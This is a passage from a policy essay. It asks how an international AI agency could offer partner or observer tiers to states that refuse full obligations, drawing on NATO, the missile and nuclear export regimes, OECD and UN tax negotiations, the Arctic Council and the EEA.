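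At a testing facility, each test of a model would take up specialists and computing power, so a state that orders one should pay towards it. The agency could share its methods and harmless results without charge, according to committee level. The OECD already charges for some of its work this way. In programmes that are optional for members, Associates pay on the same basis as members, or one and a half times the Participant fee if that is higher.

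Payment is a poor test of whether a state should have access to frontier models, since a government can pay in full and still let the weights leak. An agency would first have to examine the state's security and its rules on use, much as an OECD committee assesses a would-be Associate's policies. It could then allot use to each state that passed, based partly on its dues. A state that opted out of the security rules would have to lose access at once, whereas the OECD and CERN normally give a partner or associate much longer. Either side can end an OECD Associate's status with 12 months' notice, and CERN acts on late payment only after a full year of arrears.

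An AI agency should not copy CERN's ceiling on staff posts. If a country's share of jobs depended on its dues, most inspectors would come from the rich countries that own the large data centres, and the countries that most needed trained officials would have the fewest staff there.

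## Arrangements for states that refuse the full obligations

An AI agency can bargain over dues and committee seats, but some states will refuse its central duty whatever they are offered. For the United States or China, that duty would probably be inspection. Other states may accept all the rules and still not get a seat because a member objects. NATO, the Western military alliance, has dealt for three decades with countries that do not want its central duty. The groups that control missile and nuclear exports have dealt both with states that refuse the main obligations and with states whose membership is blocked.

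### What NATO shares with partners and what it withholds

NATO's members promise to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. The Partnership for Peace, which NATO launched in 1994 mainly for former communist countries, offers military cooperation without that promise.

A state joining NATO's Partnership for Peace first tells NATO what political steps it will take, such as opening its defence budget to scrutiny, and what forces it could make available. NATO proposes exercises and other activities, and the two sides agree on an individual programme. Under the 1994 framework document, partners that join NATO's planning and exercises receive some of the technical data their forces need to operate alongside NATO's. Partners cover their own costs and can send liaison officers to Brussels. If a partner sees a direct threat to its territory, independence or security, NATO promises only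 to "consult" it. *Partnership For Peace*, a US Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that the partnership neither extends the mutual defence commitment to partners nor promises them membership.

Partners can now choose from about 1,400 activities, according to NATO's *Partnership for Peace programme* (2024). They can also leave and return easily. Malta joined in 1995, suspended its participation the next year and came back in 2008.

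In 2014 NATO created "enhanced opportunities" status, a closer form of partnership for countries that make large and sustained contributions to its work. Australia, Finland, Georgia, Jordan and Sweden received it soon afterwards and Ukraine in June 2020, according to NATO's *Partnership Interoperability Initiative* (2025). Ukrinform's *NATO promises Ukraine new opportunities under EOP program* says Ukraine could expect more exercises, more shared information and better access to programmes that help forces work together. Ukraine still had no vote and no defence guarantee. NATO's members also decide which partners' contributions qualify. In the Atlantic Council's *NATO upgrades Ukraine*, Alexander Vershbow, a former NATO deputy secretary general, called the 2020 decision long overdue and said that NATO had unfairly passed over Ukraine in 2014.

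NATO's *Individually Tailored Partnership Programmes* (2024) describes how NATO has been moving its work with each partner into a single four-year plan since 2021. NATO and the partner agree on objectives and on goals with milestones, and NATO sets out how it will help. It assesses progress in the second and fourth years, and after the fourth-year assessment its members recommend goals for the next plan. Partners that want closer military cooperation can add a two-year cycle of targets and reviews.

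An AI agency could use this timetable almost unchanged. A fixed end date gives both sides a regular chance to add or remove benefits, so the agency could offer less in the next plan to a partner that had missed its goals and would not need to expel it.

### Partners that wanted the limit and partners that did not

Austria and Switzerland would have to give up their neutrality to promise to defend other countries. NATO partnership appeals to them partly because it carries no mutual defence guarantee, and it still lets them train with the alliance's forces and join peacekeeping missions. Finland and Sweden took a similar view until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which both joined NATO.

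Georgia and Ukraine wanted the guarantee. Both had been partners since 1994, and in April 2008 NATO's leaders declared that they would one day become members. Russia invaded Georgia four months later. It seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion less than two years after Ukraine received enhanced status. Many NATO members have since chosen to send Ukraine weapons, but the partnership did not require them to.

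Comparing these NATO partners suggests that the same status can suit one state and leave another exposed. The comparison does not show whether partnership made an attack more or less likely, because NATO members almost surround Austria and Switzerland, while Georgia and Ukraine border Russia. More exercises with NATO could not have solved the problem for Georgia and Ukraine, because they lacked the collective defence guarantee that NATO reserves for members.

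NATO's arrangement with neutral states such as Austria is fair because neither side has to defend the other. An AI agency could similarly match the benefits it withholds to the obligations a state declines. A state that refused to admit inspectors to its data centres would lose access to anything that is dangerous without inspection, but could keep the other benefits. The agency should also say in advance which emergencies it would help a partner with, so that a close partner does not assume it has a member's protection.

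### Following missile export rules without a seat

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of 35 countries that restrict exports of missiles, large drones and the equipment to make them. (It calls these countries "partners", but they are full members.) They are strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and rarely approve their export. The MTCR has no treaty, secretariat or inspections. Each government applies the MTCR's guidelines through its own laws.

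A non-member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) can become an adherent by writing to the French foreign ministry, which handles the group's papers. According to the MTCR's *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), the adherent commits to control every item on the group's list, "including any subsequent changes". Only members decide on those changes, so an adherent promises to follow future rules it cannot vote on. The MTCR's *Membership* page names four adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. The group has no observers.

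At least two of the four seem to have wanted to join the missile regime. *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) quotes no member on the record, but it cites an official who attended that year's meeting and said Russia had objected to admitting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Estonia and Latvia had pledged the year before to follow the regime's guidelines. They therefore have the duties of membership without a say in decisions, and following the guidelines will not be enough to get them admitted.

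Members brief adherents and other non-members on changes to the list and offer practical help with export controls. American law gives adherents a more valuable benefit. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president to penalise foreign companies that knowingly supply certain missile technology to a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". The penalties include at least two years without the relevant US government contracts and export licences. The penalties generally do not apply if an adherent's government authorised the sale or if the buyer is in an adherent country.

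U.S. law defines an adherent more narrowly than the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does. A non-member qualifies only if it controls missile technology under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. For understandings reached after 1 January 2000, the U.S. Code requires a specific agreement, so declaring adherence in a letter to Paris may not be enough. An AI agency should ensure that its members' laws recognise its list of adherents, or a state could accept the rules and still face export penalties.

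Adherents also receive less information. If one member refuses to export an item, the others agree to consult it before considering a similar sale. Adherents are outside this arrangement, so one that never hears of the refusal could approve a similar sale. An AI agency would have good reason to share refused chip orders with every state that applies its export rules.

Membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) gives a state no right to other members' technology, so full members and adherents differ mainly in votes and information. Adherence is therefore a weak rival to membership, but a state that wants technology has little reason to choose either. Members may also loosen rules that adherents have copied. In September 2025 the United States announced changes to how it applies the MTCR guidelines, and *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank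 CSIS, argues for much looser treatment of American missile exports. An adherent that kept to the older interpretation could lose sales to the United States, which helped write the guidelines.

### China's pledge and India's seat

China has promised several times to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), usually in exchange for relief from American sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over transfers to Pakistan and lifted them each time after China agreed to abide by the MTCR's terms (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). Less than an hour after China made a more detailed pledge in November 2000, the United States announced that it would waive sanctions for past transfers and again consider applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. China therefore received much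 of its reward before anyone could see whether it would comply.

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but members could not agree to admit it because of concerns about its export record, according to a US official cited in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. More than 20 years later, it is still not a member. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that official American sources indicate that the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems itself, but that Chinese companies continue to supply missile programmes abroad. In April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of ballistic missile equipment. China has rejected similar accusations in the past, but these American findings suggest that a pledge can change what a government does directly without making it police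 its companies.

India began aligning its export rules with those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2005, under a joint statement with the United States, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. When India applied for membership in 2015, Italy blocked it, apparently because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had arrested after the death of a fisherman. India joined in June 2016. The Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016) cites an official who said that one of India's main motives was to strengthen its case for joining the group that controls nuclear exports.

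Under the MTCR's consensus rule, members kept China out over its missile exports and delayed India's admission over an unrelated dispute involving fishermen. An AI agency could reduce unrelated objections by requiring a member that objects to a candidate to name the published criterion the candidate fails. Members could still invent reasons, but they would have to find plausible ones about AI.

### The 2008 nuclear exemption for India

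The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. From 1992, except when supplying the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, its members refused most nuclear exports to states that did not place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The rule blocked most exports to India, which has never joined the NPT and keeps its weapons programme closed to inspectors. In September 2008, after a three-year American campaign, the NSG's 45 members exempted India from the rule.

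The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists seven commitments and actions by India:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones;
- negotiating a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities;
- accepting an additional protocol for them;
- not spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- running an effective national system of export controls;
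- following the NSG's own lists and guidelines;
- continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

In return, NSG members could sell India nuclear material and equipment for safeguarded civilian facilities. The NSG also asked its chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines. India would therefore be consulted on the rules without being a member, which is more than the MTCR formally offers its adherents.

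Supporters saw the exemption as a way to extend nuclear restraints to India. *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the exemption gave India rights and responsibilities broadly equivalent to those of NPT members and bound it to the standards of other nuclear-armed states. India kept part of the bargain. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power* (2014), it ratified an additional protocol in 2014 and planned to place two more power reactors under safeguards. India was very unlikely to give up its weapons in any case, so the realistic alternative was probably fewer safeguards.

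Critics thought the nuclear deal with India rewarded it for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Squassoni (2008) called the deal a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime because India would have "none of the responsibilities required by the treaty" but many of the benefits. Goldschmidt (2011) reported a wide belief among nuclear policy specialists that it damaged the regime's credibility. Most NPT members had given up the right to nuclear weapons, partly in exchange for civilian technology, and India now had access to that technology while keeping its weapons. Imported fuel for power reactors could also free India's own uranium for military use.

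The terms were hard to enforce. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted trade to stop if India tested another weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The final version provides only for consultations. The NSG decides by consensus, so a single member could prevent the others from ending the exemption as a group, although each government could still stop its own sales.

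The exemption seems to have secured some additional restraint, though less than the list of seven suggests. India had already halted its tests, and an additional protocol adds little when inspectors cannot enter the military facilities. The greater harm came from what other states could infer from the exemption. A state that left the NPT to seek the same terms would need every NSG member's consent, so few could expect to copy India. But the NSG set no general test that another state outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, could try to meet. China has built reactors in Pakistan, and the United States argues that only the first two are consistent with China's commitments to the NSG. China's nuclear trade with Pakistan began before the exemption, which therefore did not cause it but probably made American objections less persuasive.

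### When partnering beats joining

Partner status needs to offer enough benefits to give states that refuse the full duties a reason to cooperate, but if it offers most of the agency's benefits, fewer states will have a reason to accept those duties.

Let B be the value of full benefits to a state, C the burden of full duties, c the burden of a partner's duties, and s the share of the benefits that partners receive. The state's net gain is then:

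- from joining: B − C
- from partnering: sB − c
- from staying out: 0

The state prefers joining to partnering when the benefits reserved for members outweigh the extra duties ((1 − s)B > C − c). It prefers partnering to staying out when the benefits partners receive outweigh the duties they take on (sB > c).

Suppose three states each value full benefits at 10 and would find a partner's duties a burden of 2 (these numbers are invented). Full duties would be a burden of 4 to a willing state, 7 to a hesitant one and 14 to one that refuses them. Full membership would therefore bring the first two states net gains of 6 and 3, and the third a net loss of 4.

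| Partners' share of benefits | Net gain from partnering | Willing state | Hesitant state | Refusing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | Joins | Joins | Stays out |
| 40% | 2 | Joins | Joins | Partners |
| 70% | 5 | Joins | Partners | Partners |
| 90% | 7 | Partners | Partners | Partners |

Between 20% and 50%, the agency keeps the hesitant state as a member and still attracts the refusing one. At 90% it has three partners and no members. If partners' duties were worth 4 instead of 2, the useful range would rise to between 40% and 70%. The agency can therefore offer a generous partner status if partners take on substantial duties, such as reporting incidents and securing data centres.

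The agency would not know these numbers, and states would have reasons to mislead it. A hesitant government could exaggerate its objections to inspection to try to get a partner's terms. India's case was unusual because nobody seriously doubted its refusal. Tailored deals invite such bargaining more than a published list does. An agency that copies NATO's individual programmes should therefore tailor only the activities and keep the main exchange of duties for benefits the same for everyone.

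The comparison also assumes that all three states value the benefits equally. The United States already has the best chips and many of the best models, so full benefits might be worth only 1 or 2 to it. In that case, no share of them would outweigh even light duties. To attract such a state, the agency would need to offer something the state cannot produce alone, such as reliable information about other countries' incidents and large training runs.

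### Warnings, testing help, models and chips

An agency could safely give every state basic testing methods, small numbers of chips, supervised use of ordinary models and warnings of AI incidents. It should attach conditions to anything else, because cutting a state off later cannot undo some kinds of access.

Warnings are the easiest information to share with these states. If criminals start using a model to break into hospital systems, a country that wasn't warned becomes an easy target, and attackers can use its computers against members. Until the developer has fixed the flaw, the agency should leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack. Partners could receive fuller analysis in exchange for reporting their own incidents.

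Free warnings make it somewhat harder to attract partners. Suppose they account for 2 of the 10 points of benefit in the earlier example. A state outside the agency now gets 2 points without becoming a partner, while a partner gets those 2 plus a share of the remaining 8. The range of shares that attracts the refusing state and keeps the hesitant one shrinks from 20–50% of all the benefits to 25–37.5% of the remaining 8 points. Free warnings are still worthwhile because members are safer when other countries can respond to an incident.

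Access to testing help should depend on the kind of help. Training courses and basic methods can go to everyone, while the agency could reserve its specialists' time for members and for partners that share their results. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon are more sensitive, because the questions and successful answers may be dangerous. Only governments with secure laboratories should receive these tests. The agency could follow NATO, which gives technical data to partners that need it for the exercises they take part in.

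For models, the form of access matters most, because a company can close an account but cannot recall copied weights. Partners could therefore use many models under supervision without accepting full inspection. However, the agency should support transferring the weights of the most dangerous models only to states that accept its strictest security checks, whatever their formal status.

Suppliers can sell most states small orders of chips, well below the compute threshold, but should sell large clusters only to data centres open to inspection, much as the NSG limits nuclear sales to India to civilian facilities under safeguards. This would have the same weakness as the India arrangement, because a state that makes its own chips could use imported ones for civilian work and its own for a secret training run. Inspecting individual data centres would therefore work fairly well for a country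 that imports all its chips and much less well for China.

The agency should deliver large orders in stages and check compliance before each one, so that a partner does not receive everything in exchange for a promise, as China nearly did in 2000. Deliveries should also stop automatically if a partner blocks an agreed inspection or hides a serious incident, and resume only if most of the members vote to restore them. This would prevent one friendly government from keeping a partner's supply going, as it can with an exemption under the NSG's procedure.

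## Whether a seat brings influence: tax talks, the Arctic Council and the European Economic Area

States that accept a lower tier usually hope to influence the rules as well as receive benefits. Three long-running arrangements offer evidence on whether they succeed. In talks on corporate tax, more than a hundred states outside the OECD have the same formal say as its members. Observers at the Arctic Council can attend meetings but cannot make decisions. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt much of the EU's law without voting on it.

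### Equal footing in corporate tax

For about half a century, OECD members wrote the most influential rules on taxing multinational companies. These rules help determine how a company divides its profits among the countries where it operates, and so how much each government can tax. In 2016 the OECD and the G20, a group of large economies, opened the work to others through the Inclusive Framework. Members from outside the OECD take part as Associates, the highest of the OECD's partner levels, on an equal footing with OECD members. The Framework decides by consensus, so in principle any member can hold up a decision.

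Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu?*, examined how much influence this gave lower-income countries. In late 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 48 negotiators, policymakers and others involved in the talks. They also studied attendance records and policy documents, and followed eight cases in detail, seven at the OECD or the Inclusive Framework and one at the UN's tax committee. In each OECD case, somebody had claimed success for developing countries, so these cases are good evidence of how such countries succeed but weak evidence of how often they do.

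The Framework had 137 members by then, but its growth had hardly increased the number of lower-income countries at the technical meetings. Between 2015 and 2019, countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67% of the members but 11% of the people attending the working parties, where officials draft the rules. On average, each OECD or G20 member sent about 16 times as many people as each of the other members. The Steering Group, which handles politically sensitive decisions, looked more equal, because half of its 24 members came from outside the OECD. Some of these 12 negotiated effectively, while others seldom attended or spoke.

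Christensen and colleagues attribute this partly to obstacles common to most international bodies and partly to how the OECD works. The talks moved fast, regular trips to Paris were expensive, and the OECD did not routinely translate papers and meetings in time. One official from an emerging economy described reading documents on the plane and then, during the meeting, running a department back home.

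Lower-income countries had little effect on a 2015 OECD decision that both the OECD and the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of tax authorities, later presented as a success for developing countries. The decision partly endorsed taxing commodity exports based on published market prices, which companies cannot easily manipulate. According to the interviews, larger economies, especially Argentina, had pushed for this method. ATAF and several African countries joined the talks as observers in January 2015, after the OECD had published a draft, and the final text was weaker than the draft.

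In 2018 African officials won a narrow but real change to OECD guidance on taxing the local branches of foreign companies. African governments feared that the guidance would endorse an approach that tends to move taxable profit from the branch's country to the head office's. Other delegates had repeatedly overlooked their objections, so when the OECD was about to approve the guidance, the African delegates jointly withheld consensus. The final guidance states that it does not extend the approach to countries that have not adopted it. A smaller developed country had raised the same point earlier and given up.

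African countries could withhold consensus in 2018 because they now had an equal say, which they had lacked as observers in 2015. They were also better prepared, because an ATAF committee now met before the main sessions to agree on a position, and a few experts who attended regularly could speak for all 38 ATAF members. Both changes were probably necessary for the result, but their effects can't be separated by comparing these two cases.

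A broader attempt had mixed results. In late 2018 the G24, a group of developing countries, proposed taxing digital companies in countries where they have many sales and users, even without an office there. The OECD's compromise left out all the main technical parts of the proposal, but it included a simpler method for some tax calculations, which an OECD staff member credited to developing countries. OECD staff also began consulting the G24 before circulating papers.

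Many lower-income countries joined the Framework without intending to influence its standards. Some wanted technical help or prestige, and others joined under pressure from the EU. Low attendance therefore does not always mean that a country wanted influence and failed to get it.

Staff shortages remained a problem in 2023, when Cadzow, Hearson and colleagues interviewed 33 officials from 27 countries, most of them lower-middle-income, for *Inclusive and Effective International Tax Cooperation* (2023). The countries' international tax policy teams ranged from less than one full-time post to about 20 people. Countries with 11 or more could follow every discussion, but even they complained that papers arrived too close to a decision. One country considered its 18 people too few because it also had to follow the work of the UN and ATAF. Officials from six countries said they lacked the budget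 to travel to meetings. Some struggled with English, and the outcome of negotiations can depend on small differences in wording.

If a country needs 11 specialists to follow everything, ATAF's 38 members working separately would need 418. Sharing a few experts costs far less, but works only on questions where the countries agree.

### From the OECD to the UN

Many governments unhappy with the OECD's process stayed in the Inclusive Framework and used their numbers at the UN to start a second set of talks. In November 2023 Nigeria, acting for the African states, asked a General Assembly committee to back a UN convention on tax. The committee agreed by 125 votes to 48, with nine abstentions. Austaxpolicy's *125 countries vote for creating a UN tax convention* lists Norway and Iceland among the abstainers. The full Assembly approved the resolution a month later by 111 votes to 46, according to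 Bloomberg Law's *UN General Assembly Passes Resolution for Tax Framework Treaty* (2023). When the Assembly adopted the negotiators' mandate in December 2024, only nine countries voted against it, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while EU members abstained, according to EY (2025).

The new talks gave developing countries a kind of power they lacked at the OECD. In February 2025 France and several other European states proposed that negotiators decide only by consensus. The proposal lost by 98 votes to 42, with ten abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). If consensus fails, two-thirds of the states present and voting can now adopt a protocol, one of the detailed agreements attached to the convention. The convention itself apparently needs only a simple majority.

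The 98 states had 70% of the votes cast, so the same coalition could adopt a protocol even if the other 42 objected. It would lose the required majority if five of its members changed sides.

A majority can outvote the losing side but cannot make it join the treaty. The American delegates walked out on the first day of the February session, after announcing that the United States would reject the result. In August 2026 one of the officials leading the work on cross-border services repeated that a majority would decide if consensus failed. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions would apply to which of their existing tax treaties, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). Developing countries might therefore win the vote on a strong protocol but find that the countries whose companies they most want to tax have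 opted out of its key provisions.

The August session worked from the first full draft of the convention. *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (Africa Confidential, 2026) called it an important procedural gain for African negotiators but not a substantive breakthrough. The next session began in Nairobi on 30 November. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) lists three more sessions for 2027, before the text goes to the General Assembly that September.

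Older rules still shape the new talks. The campaign group Tax Justice Network reported from Nairobi that Norway, the United Kingdom, Germany and others thought an OECD-backed convention already covered the proposed duties on administrative assistance. Kenya replied that existing standards should adapt to the new convention. It had argued in August that many UN members were absent when governments wrote those standards.

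Moving tax talks to the UN also has drawbacks. In the 2023 interviews, officials from seven countries expected the UN to listen to them more, but officials from five worried about its secretariat's resources or technical skill. A French-speaking official said their country had a working relationship with the OECD on tax but only a diplomatic one with the UN. Cadzow and colleagues had UN funding for the study and drew partly on a UN list of contacts, which makes the doubts about the UN more convincing.

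The Inclusive Framework adopted an arrangement that its most powerful members had already settled. In June 2025 the US Treasury secretary got the other G7 governments to promise to exempt American companies from parts of the global minimum tax. In exchange, he persuaded Republicans in Congress to drop a retaliatory tax, according to the trade newspaper Transport Topics. In January 2026 the Framework's 147 members agreed to a package that put the exemption into effect. Writing for the Tax Justice Network, Agata (2026) called it a "closed-door OECD deal" in *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft*.

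According to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, a country's own top-up tax remains a primary way to protect its tax base. A developing country with such a tax can therefore still collect it on local profits that would otherwise be taxed below the minimum rate. That is valuable, but it is hard to believe that 147 governments with equal influence would have started from an exemption for American companies.

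### Observers at the Arctic Council

The Arctic Council is a forum of the eight states with territory in the Arctic. To become an observer, a state must recognise the eight members' sovereignty and jurisdiction there, respect the interests of Indigenous peoples and show that it can contribute to the Council's work. The members admit observers by consensus, and under rules adopted in 2013, observers cannot become members.

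Observers at the Arctic Council have no vote, but they may attend its meetings and join working groups on subjects such as pollution and emergencies. They may also lead a project, but only with the members' support. Some members had reason to keep outsiders weak, as officials in Denmark, Iceland and Norway feared that environmental groups would use the Council to attack whaling.

Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples cannot vote either, but they have a stronger position because the members have to consult them fully before deciding. An AI agency could give associates a similar right to be consulted on rules that would bind them.

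Attendance varies widely among Arctic Council observers with the same rights. In *Exploring Different Levels of Stakeholder Activity in International Institutions*, Knecht and Keil compare three state observers using records of the Council's meetings from 1998 to 2015. They call the Netherlands a regular visitor, Germany a late bloomer and South Korea an overachiever. How much each government wanted from the Council probably mattered more than money, since all three countries are rich.

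The records are an imperfect measure of interest, because each working group's chair sends the invitations and can limit the size of delegations. Observers can still ask to attend. In November 2013 Singapore, which had just gained observer status, asked to attend a meeting on emergencies to share its experience of an oil spill, and the working group agreed.

Data on observers' contributions are less encouraging. Polar Connection's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* found that only one observer, the Nordic Environment Finance Corporation, was leading a project, and it describes that observer as really an extension of the Nordic members. It also describes observers' participation in the working groups as inconsistent. Tsaritova has since extended the attendance data beyond 2017 for non-state observers, starting with a working group on the marine environment.

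Leading a project is a demanding test of an observer's influence, because observers need a member's support to lead one and can supply useful data without doing so. Observers also meet Arctic officials in private, where any influence would leave little trace. The safest conclusion is that observer status gives a motivated state access to people and information, but many states use it only occasionally.

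### EU law without a vote

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. Their experts can contribute while the European Commission drafts a law, but EU governments and the European Parliament then decide on it without the three states. If the law concerns the single market, a joint committee of the EU and the three states adds it to the EEA Agreement, and each state applies it at home. The three can refuse the law at that stage, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement.

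In January 2010, Norway's government appointed the independent EEA Review Committee to examine the arrangement. The committee published its report, *Outside and Inside*, in 2012. EFTA, the trade association to which the three states and Switzerland belong, summarised the report's figures in its slides on the review (2012). The committee estimated that Norway took part in about three-quarters as much EU cooperation as the most integrated member states. The agreements had led to changes in about a third of Norwegian laws.

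The committee found that Norway's parliament had voted 287 times on matters arising from the country's agreements with the EU, and that 265 of those votes were unanimous. It also found 17 cases in which Norway might have used its right to refuse a law, but Norway had never used that right.

The votes were unanimous probably because Norwegian parties liked the rules and also saw no point in opposing something the EU had already decided. The committee described the two decades to 2011 as a golden era and found that the agreement suited Norway well. But Federal Union's *The democratic deficit is the price Norway pays* quotes the committee as calling Norway's obligation in practice to adopt EU policies and rules the "most problematic aspect" of the relationship.

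The unused right of refusal suggests that a veto is worth little when using it would risk access to a large market. A state that depends on an AI agency's leading members for chips could likewise have a formal right to reject a new rule but be unable to risk losing its supply.

Professor Erik Oddvar Eriksen of the University of Oslo later reached a harsher conclusion, arguing that countries closely tied to the EU lose self-rule whatever form their agreement takes. In his view, Switzerland, which has a set of separate agreements with the EU, fares no better than Norway or Iceland. If he is right, an AI agency could not solve the problem by negotiating a special agreement with each associate, as long as the members still made rules that the associate had to adopt.

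The three EEA states outside the EU have a similar place in the EU's work on AI. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are observers on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates how national authorities apply the EU's AI Act. Each EU country has a representative with a vote. As observers, the three states can hear how other regulators interpret the rules and can raise their own problems. A vote on the Board would help them less than a vote on the Act would have, because the Board cannot change the law.

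### What a full vote would cure

Norway and the poorer members of the Inclusive Framework have nearly opposite problems. Norway has money, experienced officials and long contact with the people who write EU rules, but it cannot vote on those rules. A low-income member of the Framework has an equal formal say but may have only one person following several sets of negotiations. Calling both second-class participants hides their need for different remedies.

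| Cause of weak influence | Clear example | Would a full vote cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda fixed before entry | African observers joining the 2015 work on commodity prices after the draft appeared | Partly |
| No vote | Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein on EU law | Yes |
| Late or untranslated documents | Inclusive Framework papers | No |
| Too few staff | Framework members with one official or fewer on international tax | No |
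| Dependence on leading states | Norway's unused right to refuse EU laws | Only slightly |

The obvious remedy for Norway is a vote, though its value would depend on how the organisation makes decisions. One vote among 150 rarely changes the result under majority rule, but a single state can block a decision that requires consensus if it is willing to annoy the other members. The African delegates blocked a decision together in 2018, which was safer because a powerful government can punish one country more easily than a whole continent.

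States that join late can use their vote to block a text, but they still have to work from somebody else's draft. At the UN, the African states proposed the tax convention themselves and helped write the negotiators' mandate, but they have still spent much of 2026 arguing about how far to defer to earlier agreements among OECD countries. Founders of an AI agency could avoid some of this by inviting future associates to help draft the treaty, as the Council of Europe did with eleven non-members for its AI convention.

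Late circulation of papers is the easiest problem to fix. An AI agency could bar decisions on any proposal until every participant has had it for six weeks in a language its officials can use. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, and members would have to avoid using it for ordinary business.

Shortages of staff are much harder to fix. Cadzow and colleagues compared tax with other fields, including trade, health and climate, and found no organisation that actively evened out countries' capacity to negotiate. Those that made allowances mostly did so after the negotiations, for example by giving poorer countries more time to apply the rules. Such allowances make the rules less of a burden but don't improve them. Training helps, but trained officials leave, and the 2023 interviews suggest that countries gain influence when the same expert attends for years. An agency that wanted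 useful participation from small states would therefore do better to fund a few long-term posts than many short trips.

A country can remain dependent on others even after voting rules change. Hearson, Heitmüller and Dierich (2026) found in *Global Rules, Local Realities* that developing countries typically adopt OECD-style tax standards, even where these fit local needs poorly. Governments worry about investment and find it hard to depart from standards that others already use. In AI, a small country with a full vote might still copy the rules of whichever power supplies its models and chips.

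A vote may also affect the other causes indirectly. Officials in a poor country can more easily persuade their finance ministry to pay for a specialist if the specialist will take part in decisions, and powerful states have more reason to consult a country whose support they need. The OECD's staff began sending papers to the G24 early once the group's members had shown they could act together. A vote gives a country a reason to prepare, but the country still has to find people to do the work.

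### Replies to the objection

Defenders of lower tiers point out that weak states often have little influence even as full members. The tax talks support this. The smaller developed country that gave up its objection before 2018 could take part fully but still felt outnumbered, while African officials with a shorter history in the talks succeeded by organising. This is a good reason to expect little from membership alone, but not to withhold a vote, because the African officials also needed the power to refuse consensus. A state with few staff is at a further disadvantage if it has no vote, and the agency can remove that disadvantage by changing its rules.

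A fair comparison would also consider states with no seat. Courts, companies and tax authorities often treat OECD guidance as authoritative, even in countries that had no part in writing it. A government that stays out may therefore face the same rules with less warning and less training. Several officials in the 2023 interviews valued the OECD's courses, and some found its work on tax avoidance useful for their own countries.

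This argument is strongest for statuses with few duties. An Arctic Council observer that gets little from a meeting has lost mainly the cost of sending someone. But members of the Inclusive Framework have to adopt minimum standards, and some of the interviewed officials thought that the administrative costs were high and the benefits limited, so a seat could leave their countries worse off than having none. EU pressure also complicates the comparison, because a country that expects to suffer for staying out has little real choice about joining.

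The alternatives can change as well. Governments that had only the OECD process in 2016 now also have the UN talks, and states unhappy with an AI agency could put their efforts into a rival body such as WAICO. An agency could defend a poor offer as better than nothing, but that defence would weaken if another body made a better offer.

Some states knowingly choose limited status. Norwegian voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994, and the slides on the 2012 review describe the EEA as a convenient compromise in a country divided over joining. Eriksen, who is critical of the result, stresses that Norway and the others accepted EU dominance voluntarily. An AI agency should not assume that every associate wants full membership, or that a state which joined for training has failed if it never proposes a rule.

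A state's choice of a lesser status is stronger evidence of that status's value if the state could have had full membership. Norway could have had a full vote in the EU and turned it down. China and India cannot become full members of the Arctic Council however much they contribute, so their acceptance of observer status shows only that they prefer it to staying outside.

A choice can also become less informed over time. Norway agreed to the EEA in the early 1990s, but the EU has kept adding laws since, including many on subjects that few people had in mind when the agreement took effect. AI rules could change much faster, especially if the agency lowered its compute threshold every year. Pointing to an associate's original consent would then be a weak answer to its complaints, unless the agency had given it a chance to reconsider.

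## Whether lower tiers lead to full membership

A government may accept a limited say in an organisation more readily if it expects to become a full member later. How often states move from a lower tier to full membership varies greatly between organisations. Nearly half of the states that entered NATO's Partnership for Peace have joined the alliance. None of the OECD's Key Partners has become a full member of the OECD. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its members' emergency oil stocks, has an association programme, but no country that entered it has become a full IEA member.

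### Counting upgrades

| Programme | States that entered | Later full members | Years from entry to membership | The rest in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Key Partners, since 2007 | 5 | 0 | None after 19 years | Brazil and Indonesia in accession talks; China, India and South Africa not candidates |
| IEA association countries, since 2015 | 15 | 0 | None after 11 years | Brazil in the accession process; 14 still associated |
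| NATO's Partnership for Peace, since 1994 | 34 | 16 | 5 to 30, with a median of about 10 | 18 still partners |

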